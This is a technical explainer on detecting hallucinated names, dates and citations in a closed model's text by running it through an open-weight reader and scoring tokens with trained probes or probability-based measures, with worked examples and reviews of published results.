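# Using an open-weight model to detect hallucinations in text written by another model

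## How a second model reads a finished answer

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce text that sounds right but is false, such as a court case that never took place, a wrong year of birth or a citation to an article nobody wrote. Some detectors look for signs of hallucination inside the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of thousands of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes this vector and predicts a label, in this case whether the token belongs to a fabricated span, a stretch of text that is false or has no support. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to mark invented names, dates and citations in long answers while the model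 is still producing them.

Such a detector needs the model's hidden states, but companies that sell access to closed models return only text through their APIs, the programming interfaces to their servers. The alternative is to run the finished text through a second model, one whose weights anyone can download, and apply the probe to that model's hidden states. The model that produced the text is called the writer, and the open-weight model that processes it is called the reader, or surrogate. Only a handful of groups have tested this approach, most of them since 2025, and mostly on text from open models or from closed models that are now old.

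### What a closed model leaves to work with

*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) sorts detectors by the access they need. White-box detectors need the internals of the model that wrote the text, gray-box detectors need the probabilities it assigns to candidate tokens, and black-box detectors need only the text. A probe on that model's hidden states is a white-box detector, so it can't be used when the model is available only through a closed API. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) states this limitation for its own hidden-state method.

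Token probabilities are sometimes available, though less often and less fully than one might expect. According to Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, APIs typically expose the log-probabilities of only a few top candidates for each token. In the tests behind *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, returned such values for the text they generated; the other closed endpoints refused the request or returned nothing usable. Some APIs also give no scores for a text that the user supplies, which means that nobody can hand the closed model an old answer and ask how probable it finds each word. And the signal is modest where it exists. On GPT-4.1, *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) reports a mean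 AUC of 0.67 for a detector using probabilities alone, and 0.72 once the detector also took in which candidate tokens the probabilities belonged to. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

The second model may have only the prompt, the answer and perhaps a few probabilities to work with. The surrogate method uses the prompt and the answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) warns about a similar method, in which an open model computes an uncertainty score for a closed model's text. The score measures the open model's uncertainty, and the two models may differ in knowledge, style or architecture. The same warning applies to the open model's hidden states.

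### From text to flagged characters

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a setup in which a closed model answers a question and an open model then reads the question and answer as one string. The detector keeps only the open model's hidden states for the answer. The string normally follows the open model's chat format, with its markers for the user's turn and the model's turn, so the answer appears where the open model's own answer would have been.

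Next, the reader's own tokenizer splits the string into tokens. A token is stored as a number in a vocabulary, and every model family has its own vocabulary, so only text can be passed safely from one model to another. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes a crude form of the problem. Gemma 2 has a larger vocabulary than the Llama models in the paper's tests, so its output could contain token numbers that do not exist in theirs.

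The reader then makes one forward pass over the whole string without generating anything. At each position it processes the token in the text, even if it would have predicted a different one. This is called teacher forcing or forced decoding. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses a single pass over the formatted prompt plus the answer and saves the hidden states at every layer. The models in that paper read their own answers, but no step depends on which model wrote the text. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies the same kind of pass to the output of an undisclosed vision-language model, and Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, designed theirs for text from models such as GPT-4. Obeso and colleagues point out that this requires an extra pass,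 which a probe on the writing model itself would not need.

Published work differs on which layer to probe. Obeso and colleagues probe the layer 95% of the way up, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found the best layers between 13 and 18 of 32 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and between 19 and 25 of 28 in a Qwen model. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, got 95% of peak performance as early as layer 4. When Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, replaced their ranked layers with a random set, precision and recall stayed level or rose, though they tried only one random draw. The tasks in these studies are too different to rank the choices, but the signal is evidently not confined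 to one depth, and anyone with labelled examples can try several layers.

With the layer chosen, the probe turns each answer token's hidden state h into a score:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the products. The constant b is also learned, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A linear probe trains only w and b. A LoRA probe also trains low-rank adapters, which are small extra weight matrices inside the reader, so that h itself changes to suit the task. When the reader is also the writer, the adapters can change the text it writes. Obeso and colleagues add a training penalty to limit this, which is unnecessary when the reader is a separate model.

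A name or a date usually covers several tokens, so their scores need to be combined. Obeso and colleagues use the highest token score as the score for the whole span. In their example, "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and averaging would dilute its high score with the low scores of the correct tokens. They also use the maximum in training. At first, the training loss compares every token's score with the label of its span. The weight then shifts gradually to a term that depends only on the span's highest token score. This term is small when at least one token in a fabricated span scores high, or when every token in a sound span scores low.

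The system flags a span when its score crosses a threshold. The tokenizer can record where each token begins and ends in the text, so the flagged span can be mapped back to the exact characters in the answer. In the experiments, an annotator has already marked the spans, both true and false, and the probe only ranks them. A working system doesn't have these marks, so it has to either highlight single tokens or first find the names and dates by some other means.

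Labels also need to be tied to character positions in the answer and converted to token labels separately for each tokenizer. If an annotator marks tokens 7 and 8 as a false date, the same date may occupy tokens 9 to 12 under another model's tokenizer, and the old labels would fall on the wrong words. Obeso and colleagues use a language model with web search as their annotator and have it quote each span word for word. They then search the answer for the exact quotation and discard any span they cannot find, which also removes spans that the annotating model made up. Even with correct alignment, a false year may count as two positive tokens for one reader and four for another, so per-span figures are comparable between readers but per-token figures strictly are not.

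### What re-reading keeps and what it loses

When the same model writes and later reads the answer, which is called self-reading, a probe applied afterward can in principle use the same hidden states as a probe attached during generation. In a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for chat models, attention at position i covers only tokens 1 to i, so the hidden state there depends only on the weights and those tokens. Re-reading the same tokens therefore reproduces the original hidden states, and later text cannot change them. CH-Wang and colleagues rely on this when they note that one can reconstruct the hidden states from the prompt and response alone. The text must split back into the tokens the model originally produced, and the prompt must include any instructions that preceded the question.

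The best measurements come from work on a different problem, checking that a company renting out an open model runs the one it advertises. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, observe that generating and re-reading perform the same mathematical operations, but re-reading is often three to five times faster per token because it handles many positions at once. The results can differ in rounding, because computers add numbers of limited precision and the order of addition affects the last digits. For 2,000 queries to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ong and colleagues compared the final hidden state of the 2,048th generated token with the state that re-reading produced. The exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its order of magnitude, matched exactly in 99.5% of cases among the 128 largest of the state's 4,096 entries, and in 91.5% across all entries. Large mismatches were mostly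 in entries near zero.

Other sources of noise can be larger. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports shifts of 1–5% in hidden states after major updates to the software libraries that do the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues note that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the routing can depend on other customers' text in the same batch. These works compare hidden states and do not examine probes, but if h moves by a small vector d, the number inside the probe's sigmoid moves by w·d, so only tokens close to the threshold could change classification.

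A missing instruction changes the hidden states much more than rounding does. Ong and colleagues generated text under altered system prompts (the standing instructions that precede the user's question), including a short instruction to praise tacos, and checked it without the alteration. At least 67 of the 128 largest entries then had a different exponent, compared with at most 28 when the prompt was the same and only the hardware or the attention software varied. With a different model, at least 125 of the 128 differed. Two models arrange their hidden states in unrelated ways, so entry 500 in one has no counterpart in the other, and the entries would be expected to differ even if both models held the same information. A probe therefore fits only the model it was trained on, and a surrogate needs its own probe.

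Hidden states also don't show whether the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, a dishonest provider could run the model over text it didn't write and obtain states that pass the check. Any advantage a model has in reading its own text must therefore come from its weights or the context. A surrogate lacks the writer's weights, including the facts and habits they contain, and any context it isn't given, such as a hidden system prompt, retrieved documents or search results. A model that rereads its own text with the full context reproduces its original hidden states, apart from rounding differences.

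### Checking against the world and checking against documents

How much the lost weights matter depends on what counts as a hallucination, and researchers use the word for two different things.

Obeso and colleagues check answers against world knowledge. They count a name or date as fabricated if it is false or if their annotator could not find support for it. The second model is given only the question and the answer, so it can distinguish a wrong date from a right one only by using facts in its weights or the way the passage is written.

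CH-Wang and colleagues check answers against supplied documents, for example whether a summary agrees with the article it summarises. A claim that the document doesn't support counts as a hallucination even if it is true. In their example, a story mentions that a man can afford a Nubian goat, and a summary states that the Nubian goat is a British breed. The statement is correct, but it counts as a hallucination because the story doesn't say so. In a source-based task like this, the prompt contains the evidence, so a second model that receives the prompt has the evidence too. Furumai and colleagues use this by running the second model with and without the documents and comparing the hidden states. Lacking the writer's knowledge should therefore hurt the second model less here than in the world-knowledge task, and a good result in one task is only weak evidence about performance in the other.

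### One sentence, scored

Suppose a user asks a closed model who discovered penicillin and when, and it answers, "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1931." The name is right, but the discovery was in 1928. The scores below are made up, but they are calculated with the real procedure's arithmetic.

| Token | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | −2.9 | 0.05 |
| Fleming | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| discovered | −3.5 | 0.03 |
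| pen | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| icillin | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| in | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| 193 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| . | −0.4 | 0.40 |

The span "Alexander Fleming" scores 0.10, the higher of its two token scores, and "1931" scores 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector passes the name and flags the year, which occupies characters 44 to 47 of the sentence.

If the reader model's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the four digits of the year in the same sentence might score 0.08, 0.11, 0.66 and 0.79. The first two digits are correct, and nothing up to that point shows that the year will be wrong. The average score, 0.41, is under the threshold, but the detector still catches the error by using the maximum, 0.79. If the user had supplied an encyclopedia entry that gave 1931, the year would count as correct in a source-based task, and this flag would be a false alarm.

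### Measuring a detector over many spans

A single threshold gives one decision per span, but researchers judge the detector by how it ranks a whole set of spans. Suppose a set contains four fabricated spans and ten sound ones. The fabricated spans score 0.92, 0.82, 0.55 and 0.20, and the sound spans score 0.70, 0.48, 0.35, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated span scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Four fabricated spans and ten sound ones make 40 pairs. The fabricated spans at 0.92 and 0.82 each outscore all ten sound spans, the one at 0.55 outscores nine, and the one at 0.20 outscores five. The fabricated span therefore scores higher in 34 of the 40 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.85.

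Average precision, which some papers report as PR-AUC, measures how concentrated the fabricated spans are at the top of the ranking. For each fabricated span, we calculate the share of spans ranked at or above it that are fabricated, then average these shares. Here the shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/9, and their average is 0.80. Guessing would score about the share of fabricated spans in the whole set, here 4/14 or 0.29, so an average precision is hard to interpret without that share.

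Recall at 10% false positives is the share of fabricated spans the detector catches when it may wrongly flag at most 10% of the sound ones. With ten sound spans, it may wrongly flag one, so the threshold can drop to just above 0.48. Three of the four fabricated spans score above that, so recall is 75%. Whether this false positive rate is tolerable depends on the text, since a long answer with sixty correct names and dates would have about six of them wrongly flagged.

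These measures diverge when fabrications are rare. Suppose each of the ten sound spans is replaced by ten copies, giving four fabricated spans and a hundred sound ones. AUC is still 0.85 and recall at 10% false positives is still 75%, since both depend only on how the scores are distributed within each group. Average precision falls to 0.58, because the single sound span at 0.70 is now ten false alarms near the top of the list. Real data show the same effect. In one of Gupta and Buscaldi's test sets, only 2.4% of tokens begin a fabricated span, and a detector with an AUC of 0.895 for finding those tokens had an average precision of 0.362. That is fifteen times the level expected from guessing, but at most thresholds that catch a good share of the errors, a user would still get many false alarms for each real error found.

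## The earlier method: the reader's surprise at another model's words

Surrogate reading first used the reader's output probabilities rather than its hidden states. At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. If the token that follows has a low probability, or if the probability is spread over many candidates, the detector treats this as a sign of fabrication. In *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) assume that a powerful enough model should assign invented details a low probability because they deviate from what it learned in training. The method needs no labelled examples or probe.

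### Probability and entropy

The reader's surprise at the token x_i is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token:

s_i = −log p(x_i | x_<i)

Here x_<i stands for all the text before position i. Entropy measures how widely the reader spreads its probability over the vocabulary, with v running over every possible token:

H_i = −Σ_v p(v | x_<i) log p(v | x_<i)

In the penicillin example, we treat a year as one token for simplicity. After "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in", the reader might assign probabilities of 0.80 to 1928, 0.10 to 1929, 0.02 to 1931 and 0.08 to "the". With natural logarithms, its surprise at the false year 1931 is 3.91, and its surprise at the true year would have been 0.22. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases, because it depends only on the text before the year. Entropy can therefore show that the reader is unsure what comes next, but not that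 the word in the text is wrong.

Now suppose the sentence gives an obscure footballer's year of birth, and the reader spreads its probability evenly over twenty years. Each of these years, including the right one, has a surprise of 3.00, and the entropy is also 3.00. A correct date that the reader can't predict therefore looks almost as suspicious as a false date about penicillin.

### GPT-3's biographies

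*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested these scores on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), mostly about people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. OpenAI's interface still returned probabilities for this model, so the experiment could compare GPT-3's scores for its own text with those from open-weight models. The table gives average precision for finding sentences with errors, and the correlation between a passage's average score and the annotators' judgement of how inaccurate it was.

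| Model providing the probabilities | Average precision, surprise | Average precision, entropy | Correlation, surprise | Correlation, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.754 | 0.808 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.717 | 0.787 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.690 | 0.774 | −0.32 | 0.05 |
| OPT-30B | 0.677 | 0.771 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.730 | – | – |

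On single sentences, LLaMA-30B's entropy did as well as GPT-3's, although GPT-3's is a rough estimate because its interface returned only five candidates per token. Surprise transferred much less well to other models. With OPT-30B and GPT-NeoX it did worse than guessing, and the correlations were negative, so their surprise was higher on more accurate passages. Accurate passages may contain more specific names and numbers and fewer stock phrases than invented ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

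Manakul and colleagues blame differences in how models write. A common word can get a low probability just because the reader would have phrased the sentence differently. They then proposed a method that samples 20 more passages from the writer and has a model check whether each sentence of the original agrees with them. Its best version reached an average precision of 0.934 and a correlation of 0.78.

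### Two things in one number

Zhang and colleagues analyse the problem with an example about a gymnast. After "Caquatto was born in", the text could continue with a year or with a place such as West Chester or Coral Springs. The places take probability away from the year, even if the reader is quite sure which year it would be. By the rules of probability, surprise at the year splits into two parts:

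−log p(1992) = −log p(a year) − log p(1992 | a year)

Only the last term concerns the fact. Suppose the reader assigns a probability of 0.25 to years, and 80% of that to the correct year, 1992. Its surprise at 1992 is 1.39 + 0.22 = 1.61. A wrong year with 5% of the probability assigned to years would score 1.39 + 3.00 = 4.38. But if the reader assigns most of its probability to places and only 0.01 to years, the correct year scores 4.61 + 0.22 = 4.83, which is higher than the wrong year's score in the more natural sentence. The same happens with any unusual wording, and text by another model is full of it.

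Errors can also become less surprising as the text goes on. In the same example, the passage falsely claims twice that the gymnast competed at the 2012 Olympics. The reader gives "2012" a low probability the first time and a much higher one the second time, because the same claim appears earlier in the text.

The method that Zhang and colleagues built, usually called Focus, tries to correct for all this. It scores only named entities and other nouns. Before each named entity it inserts the entity's type, such as a label for dates, so that the reader expects a date and the first term in the equation shrinks. It also raises the probabilities of rare tokens, which language models tend to underestimate. The score h_i for a token is then its surprise plus 2 to the power of its entropy in bits, which is 20 for twenty equally likely years. Finally, each keyword inherits part of the suspicion attached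 to the earlier keywords it attends to:

ĥ_i = h_i + γ Σ_j w_ij ĥ_j

The weights w_ij come from the reader's attention and add up to 1, and the discount γ is set to 0.9. Suppose the first "2012" scores 5 and the second scores 1. If 60% of the second's attention weight is on the first and the rest is on keywords that score 1, its final score is 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) = 4.06.

On the GPT-3 passages, with LLaMA-30B as the reader, Zhang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.898 and a correlation of 0.77, up from 0.754 and 0.22 for plain surprise. Their results are close to those of the sampling method, but require no extra text from the writer. So the open model's probabilities contained a usable signal, but extracting it took a lot of correction, and the test was on whole sentences and passages.

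### Seventeen readers for GPT-3.5

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores can identify which words are wrong. It used 157 biographies generated by GPT-3.5, divided into 18,785 short units that the paper calls entities. These include words such as "he" and "on", which are labelled as sound. The biographies had already been split into single facts in an earlier dataset, FActScore, with each fact labelled by whether the person's Wikipedia page supports it. The researchers used GPT-4o to map these labels back onto the words, then checked and corrected the result by hand. About 15% of the entities are fabricated.

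The preprint *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* tested 17 open models as readers, with between 2.7 and 141 billion parameters. An entity's score is the average of its tokens' scores, so the other tokens can dilute the effect of a single wrong one, as with the year in the penicillin example. Besides surprise (called likelihood in the paper), entropy and Focus, the test covered two other corrections. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) takes the reader's ten most likely alternatives for a token and measures how much of their probability belongs to alternatives that agree with the text in meaning rather than contradict it. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies a token's surprise by how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed. The preprint lists the results for every reader, and the table shows the lowest and highest.

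| Score | AUC, lowest to highest reader | Average precision, lowest to highest reader |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.541–0.619 | 0.156–0.190 |
| Entropy | 0.543–0.656 | 0.165–0.236 |
| CCP | 0.555–0.571 | 0.220–0.254 |
| SAR | 0.653–0.705 | 0.233–0.279 |
| Focus | 0.744–0.785 | 0.281–0.418 |

Plain surprise is barely better than guessing, which would have an average precision of about 0.15 here. Focus with Mixtral-8x22B gives the best result, 0.785 and 0.418. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, Focus with Llama-3-8B caught 66% of the fabricated entities, and 38% of its flags were correct. With every reader except phi-2, CCP achieved its best balance by flagging everything. All five scores worked poorly on biographies with few errors, where people would presumably most want help.

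The choice of reader made little difference. In the six model families tested at two sizes, the AUC of plain surprise differed by at most 0.007 between the smaller and larger versions, and in two families the larger version did slightly worse. The best reader for plain surprise and for entropy was phi-2, the smallest of the seventeen. The one clear gain from size was Gemma 2 with Focus, where average precision rose from 0.281 with 9 billion parameters to 0.397 with 27 billion. Yeh and colleagues describe this in their text as a gain of 0.12 in AUC, but their tables show AUC rising by only 0.036. A 70-billion-parameter Llama surely knows more about minor public figures than an 8-billion one, yet using the larger model didn't help, which suggests that surprise doesn't mainly reflect knowledge of the facts.

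Part of what the better scores measure may have little to do with facts either. Proper nouns, other nouns and numbers make up about 40% of the words in these biographies. By the paper's rates, between 31% and 36% of them are wrong, compared with roughly 22% of all words. A rule that flagged every noun and number, without any language model, would therefore catch about 59% of the fabricated words and wrongly flag about 35% of the correct ones. That is an AUC of about 0.62, as good as plain surprise with the best of the seventeen readers. This is a rough estimate, and it counts words where the benchmark counts entities. Still, some of Focus's performance may come from the same effect, because Focus starts by giving everything except nouns and named entities a score of zero. Yeh and colleagues found a pattern of errors consistent with this. On named entities, Focus misses few fabrications but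 wrongly flags many correct ones. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it flags "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both correct.

Only 9% of the first six words of a sentence are fabricated, compared with 36% of the last six. Surprise alone wrongly flags more words at the start, where many continuations are plausible, and misses more errors toward the end, where the preceding words have narrowed the choice. Focus treats a word as more suspect if it attends to a doubtful earlier word, which reduces the misses near the end but also makes some correct words look suspect.

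A forum post, *False Positives in Entity-Level Hallucination Detection*, describes a test of the same five scores and also reports many false alarms, especially on technical terms and on names several tokens long. It suggests, among other causes, that a correct phrase can look doubtful just because it is rare in training data. The post gives no figures, so it adds only a little support for the pattern in HalluEntity.

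More recent detectors have improved on these results, though less in AUC than one might expect. In *Enoki* (2026), GPT-5.2, when prompted to find the errors, had an AUC of 0.776 and an average precision of 0.366 on HalluEntity. The paper's own system, which extracts separate facts from the text and verifies each one, reached 0.797 and 0.551. Different groups ran these tests, so small differences mean little, but the system's average precision is far enough above the best Focus result that it would raise noticeably fewer false alarms.

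### Confidence in the question

One way to avoid the problem of wording is to ignore the writing model's words. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, gave the same multiple-choice questions to a closed model and to Llama 2 70B. They kept the closed model's answer and used the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own chosen answer as the confidence score. They tested three closed models, GPT-4, Claude-v1.3 and GPT-3.5, on up to 250 questions from each of 12 datasets, which covered subjects such as law, medicine and chemistry.

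The alternative was to ask the closed model how confident it was. For GPT-3.5, these stated confidences had an AUC of 0.514 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and Llama 2's probabilities raised it to 0.708. The gain was smaller for Claude-v1.3, from 0.637 to 0.671, and for GPT-4 there was hardly any, from 0.646 to 0.657. A weighted mix of the two kinds of score gave 0.699 for GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and Llama 2's probabilities could break the ties. (The "AUC" in the paper's headline results is a different measure, the average accuracy when the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. For GPT-4 it rose from 80.5% to 82.1%, where random confidence would give 73.5%.)

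According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the method transfers because questions that are hard for Llama 2 are often hard for GPT-4 too. Whether GPT-4 answered a question correctly correlated at 0.39 with whether the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did, and at 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Llama 2 isn't given the writer's answer, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same score. And the more questions the writer can answer that the reader can't, the less the reader's difficulty with a question helps predict the writer's mistakes. The falling gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 fit this, though three writers are too few to establish a trend. For a long biography, a score like this could at most suggest that the subject is obscure, and couldn't identify a false date.

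### What this left for hidden states

Yeh and colleagues conclude that token probabilities don't separate fabricated from sound content well enough to base a detector on, and they recommend probes on internal states as one alternative. There is good reason to expect probes to do better. The reader's probabilities reflect how predictable each token is, so odd phrasing can lower them as much as a false date does. A probe can learn from labelled examples to give more weight to features of the hidden state that go with fabrication than to those that only go with unusual wording. It also uses the state after the reader has processed the suspicious token, whereas entropy is computed from the state just before it.

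A probe still can't supply a fact that the reader never learned. Its advantage over surprise could come from the hidden states, the labelled training data, or both. The five scores in HalluEntity were not trained on labelled errors, so when a probe beats an untrained probability score, as it may in the experiment with five open models, some of the difference could come from the labels alone.

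## Five open models reading one another's long answers

Obeso and colleagues designed their probes for a model that checks its own answers, but they also ran each probe on text from four other models. The five models, with sizes in billions of parameters, were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. All are open-weight chat models from 2024 or January 2025, and each served as both writer and reader. Because the weights are open, the researchers could compare probes on an outside reader's hidden states with probes on the writer's own, which only the company itself could do for a closed model.

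### Writing and labelling the answers

The questions came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and from LongFact++, a new set about ten times as large. Most of LongFact++ consists of questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest asks for biographies, research summaries with references, and the background of well-known American court cases. Models mostly refused to answer questions about less famous cases. Every question ended with a request for as many names, numbers, places and dates as possible, so the answers contain more checkable details than ordinary chat replies, and probably more errors.

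Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model with access to web search, then picked out the names, dates, figures and citations in each answer and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Details with either of the last two labels count as fabricated. A detail counts as supported only if it is correct in the context of its sentence, so crediting a real person with somebody else's discovery is an error.

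One answer by Llama 3.1 8B describes *Riley v. California*, a Supreme Court case about searching a suspect's phone. Claude confirmed the case citation but rejected the date of the shooting that led to the arrest (April 2010 in the answer, August 2009 in the sources) and the victim's name. The answer also identified the phone as a BlackBerry Curve 8330, but Claude found no mention of the model in the sources, only of a phone. A detail like this may be invented, or it may be true but undocumented.

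In Llama 3.1 8B's answers to LongFact++, half of the marked spans have at most five tokens and nine in ten have at most thirteen. Longer spans tend to appear when every part is real but the connection is doubtful. For example, "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution, and if the claim is false, the error isn't in any single word. The method therefore covers invented names and also some false relationships, which it wasn't designed for.

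### Training the probes

The two Llama models each wrote 8,000 long answers for training, and the other three wrote 2,000 each. The Llamas also answered 3,000 trivia questions between them, which brought the total to about 25,000 labelled answers. For the main test, all five models answered the same 2,000 questions, half from LongFact and half from LongFact++. The researchers kept these questions out of every model's training data, so no reader had been trained on any model's answers to them.

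Written as a formula, the training loss with its token and span terms is:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over all marked spans s. The label y is 1 for fabricated and 0 for sound, and p_i is the probe's score for token i. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so it grows as the score moves away from the label. Most tokens lie outside the marked spans and have the label 0. To keep them from dominating the loss, the weight w_i is 10 inside marked spans and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1.

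In the penicillin example, the probe gives the four digits of the false year 1931 scores of 0.08, 0.11, 0.66 and 0.79. Their token losses before weighting are 2.53, 2.21, 0.42 and 0.24. Most of the loss comes from the first two digits, which are correct, and training on it would push the probe to give them high scores as well. The span loss uses only the highest score and is 0.24. The token loss in the early phase gives the probe many tokens to learn from, and the span loss in the later phase allows low scores on the harmless tokens in a false span.

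The researchers trained both linear and LoRA probes. The penalty that limits how far LoRA training alters the writer's output reduced accuracy only slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.894 without a penalty and 0.890 with a strong one, so a separate reader gains little from dropping it.

### Each model on its own text

The table gives the results on LongFact for the two Llama models, each reading its own answers. Recall is at 10% false positives.

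| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Llama 3.3 70B, AUC | Llama 3.3 70B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.760 | 36% | 0.706 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.742 | 29% | 0.712 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 27% | 0.714 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 59% | 0.867 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 68% | 0.905 | 72% |

The paper uses perplexity, which ranks tokens exactly as surprise does. Semantic entropy takes more compute because the model has to write ten continuations of the answer, starting just before the span. These are grouped by meaning, and the entropy measures how evenly they spread over the groups. If the ten continuations give six different birth years, the model is probably guessing. A linear probe did much better, even though it needs no extra text.

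The probes for the other three models were trained on 2,000 answers each, far less data than the Llama probes had. On LongFact, the linear probes had AUCs of 0.820 for Gemma, 0.838 for Qwen and 0.848 for Mistral. The LoRA probes reached 0.873, 0.895 and 0.889, close to the Llama results.

The next table shows the AUC of the two Llama models on other material. "Best untrained" is the highest AUC among surprise, entropy and semantic entropy.

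| Test set | 8B, best untrained | 8B, linear | 8B, LoRA | 70B, best untrained | 70B, linear | 70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact++ | 0.747 | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.739 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

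HealthBench is the most useful of these for judging long answers, because none of its questions come from the collections used in training. LongFact++ has about twenty questions on each narrow topic, so a topic could appear in both the training and the test questions. If the probes had depended on that overlap, they should have scored worse on HealthBench, but they scored nearly the same there as on LongFact.

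The TriviaQA scores are better than they would be in practice because the researchers removed the doubtful cases. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Even on this easier set, plain entropy beat the linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B. The untrained scores fell far behind in long answers, where unusual wording also raises them.

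Short answers are also poor training material for probes meant to check long ones. Linear probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples the researchers used. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than probes trained on trivia. Anyone who wants to check long reports with a surrogate therefore needs labelled long text, which is much more expensive to produce.

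Labels alone don't seem to explain the probes' advantage over the untrained scores. Obeso and colleagues also asked each Llama model directly whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination. This gave AUCs between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences to answer that question correctly barely improved the scores. They acknowledge that another prompt or training recipe might have done better, but the comparison suggests that the source of the detector's signal matters a good deal. A probe uses the hidden state at the doubtful word, while a model questioned at the end has to retrieve that information and express it as a yes or no.

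### The grid

For the cross-reading test, the researchers trained a LoRA probe for each of the five models on that model's own labelled answers. They then ran each model, with its own probe, on the test answers written by all five. Of the 25 combinations of reader and writer, five have a model reading its own answers and 20 have it reading another model's.

Outside readers typically scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of the same-model scores. If a self-reading probe has an AUC of 0.89, an outside reader would usually score between 0.85 and 0.93. It is unclear from the summary whether "same-model" means the reader's score on its own text or the writer's score on the text in question. The second comparison is the relevant one for a closed writer, because it shows how much is lost without the writer's hidden states.

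A check on the labels gives exact figures for one pair of models. On 224 answers by Llama 3.1 8B, the probe in that same model had an AUC of 0.910, and the probe in Llama 3.3 70B had 0.933. With labels from Claude Opus 4, a stronger annotator, the figures were 0.923 and 0.941. On this evidence, a larger outside model can do better than the model that wrote the text. But Llama 3.3 70B is nearly nine times as large, and if these were the probes from the main experiment, they had trained on text from all five models. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an outside model of the same size would do as well as the model that wrote the text.

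Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text. The grid is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend much on the writer. If a probe had learned to detect, say, an internal state that occurs only when Gemma is making something up, it should have failed on Qwen's text, which a different network wrote.

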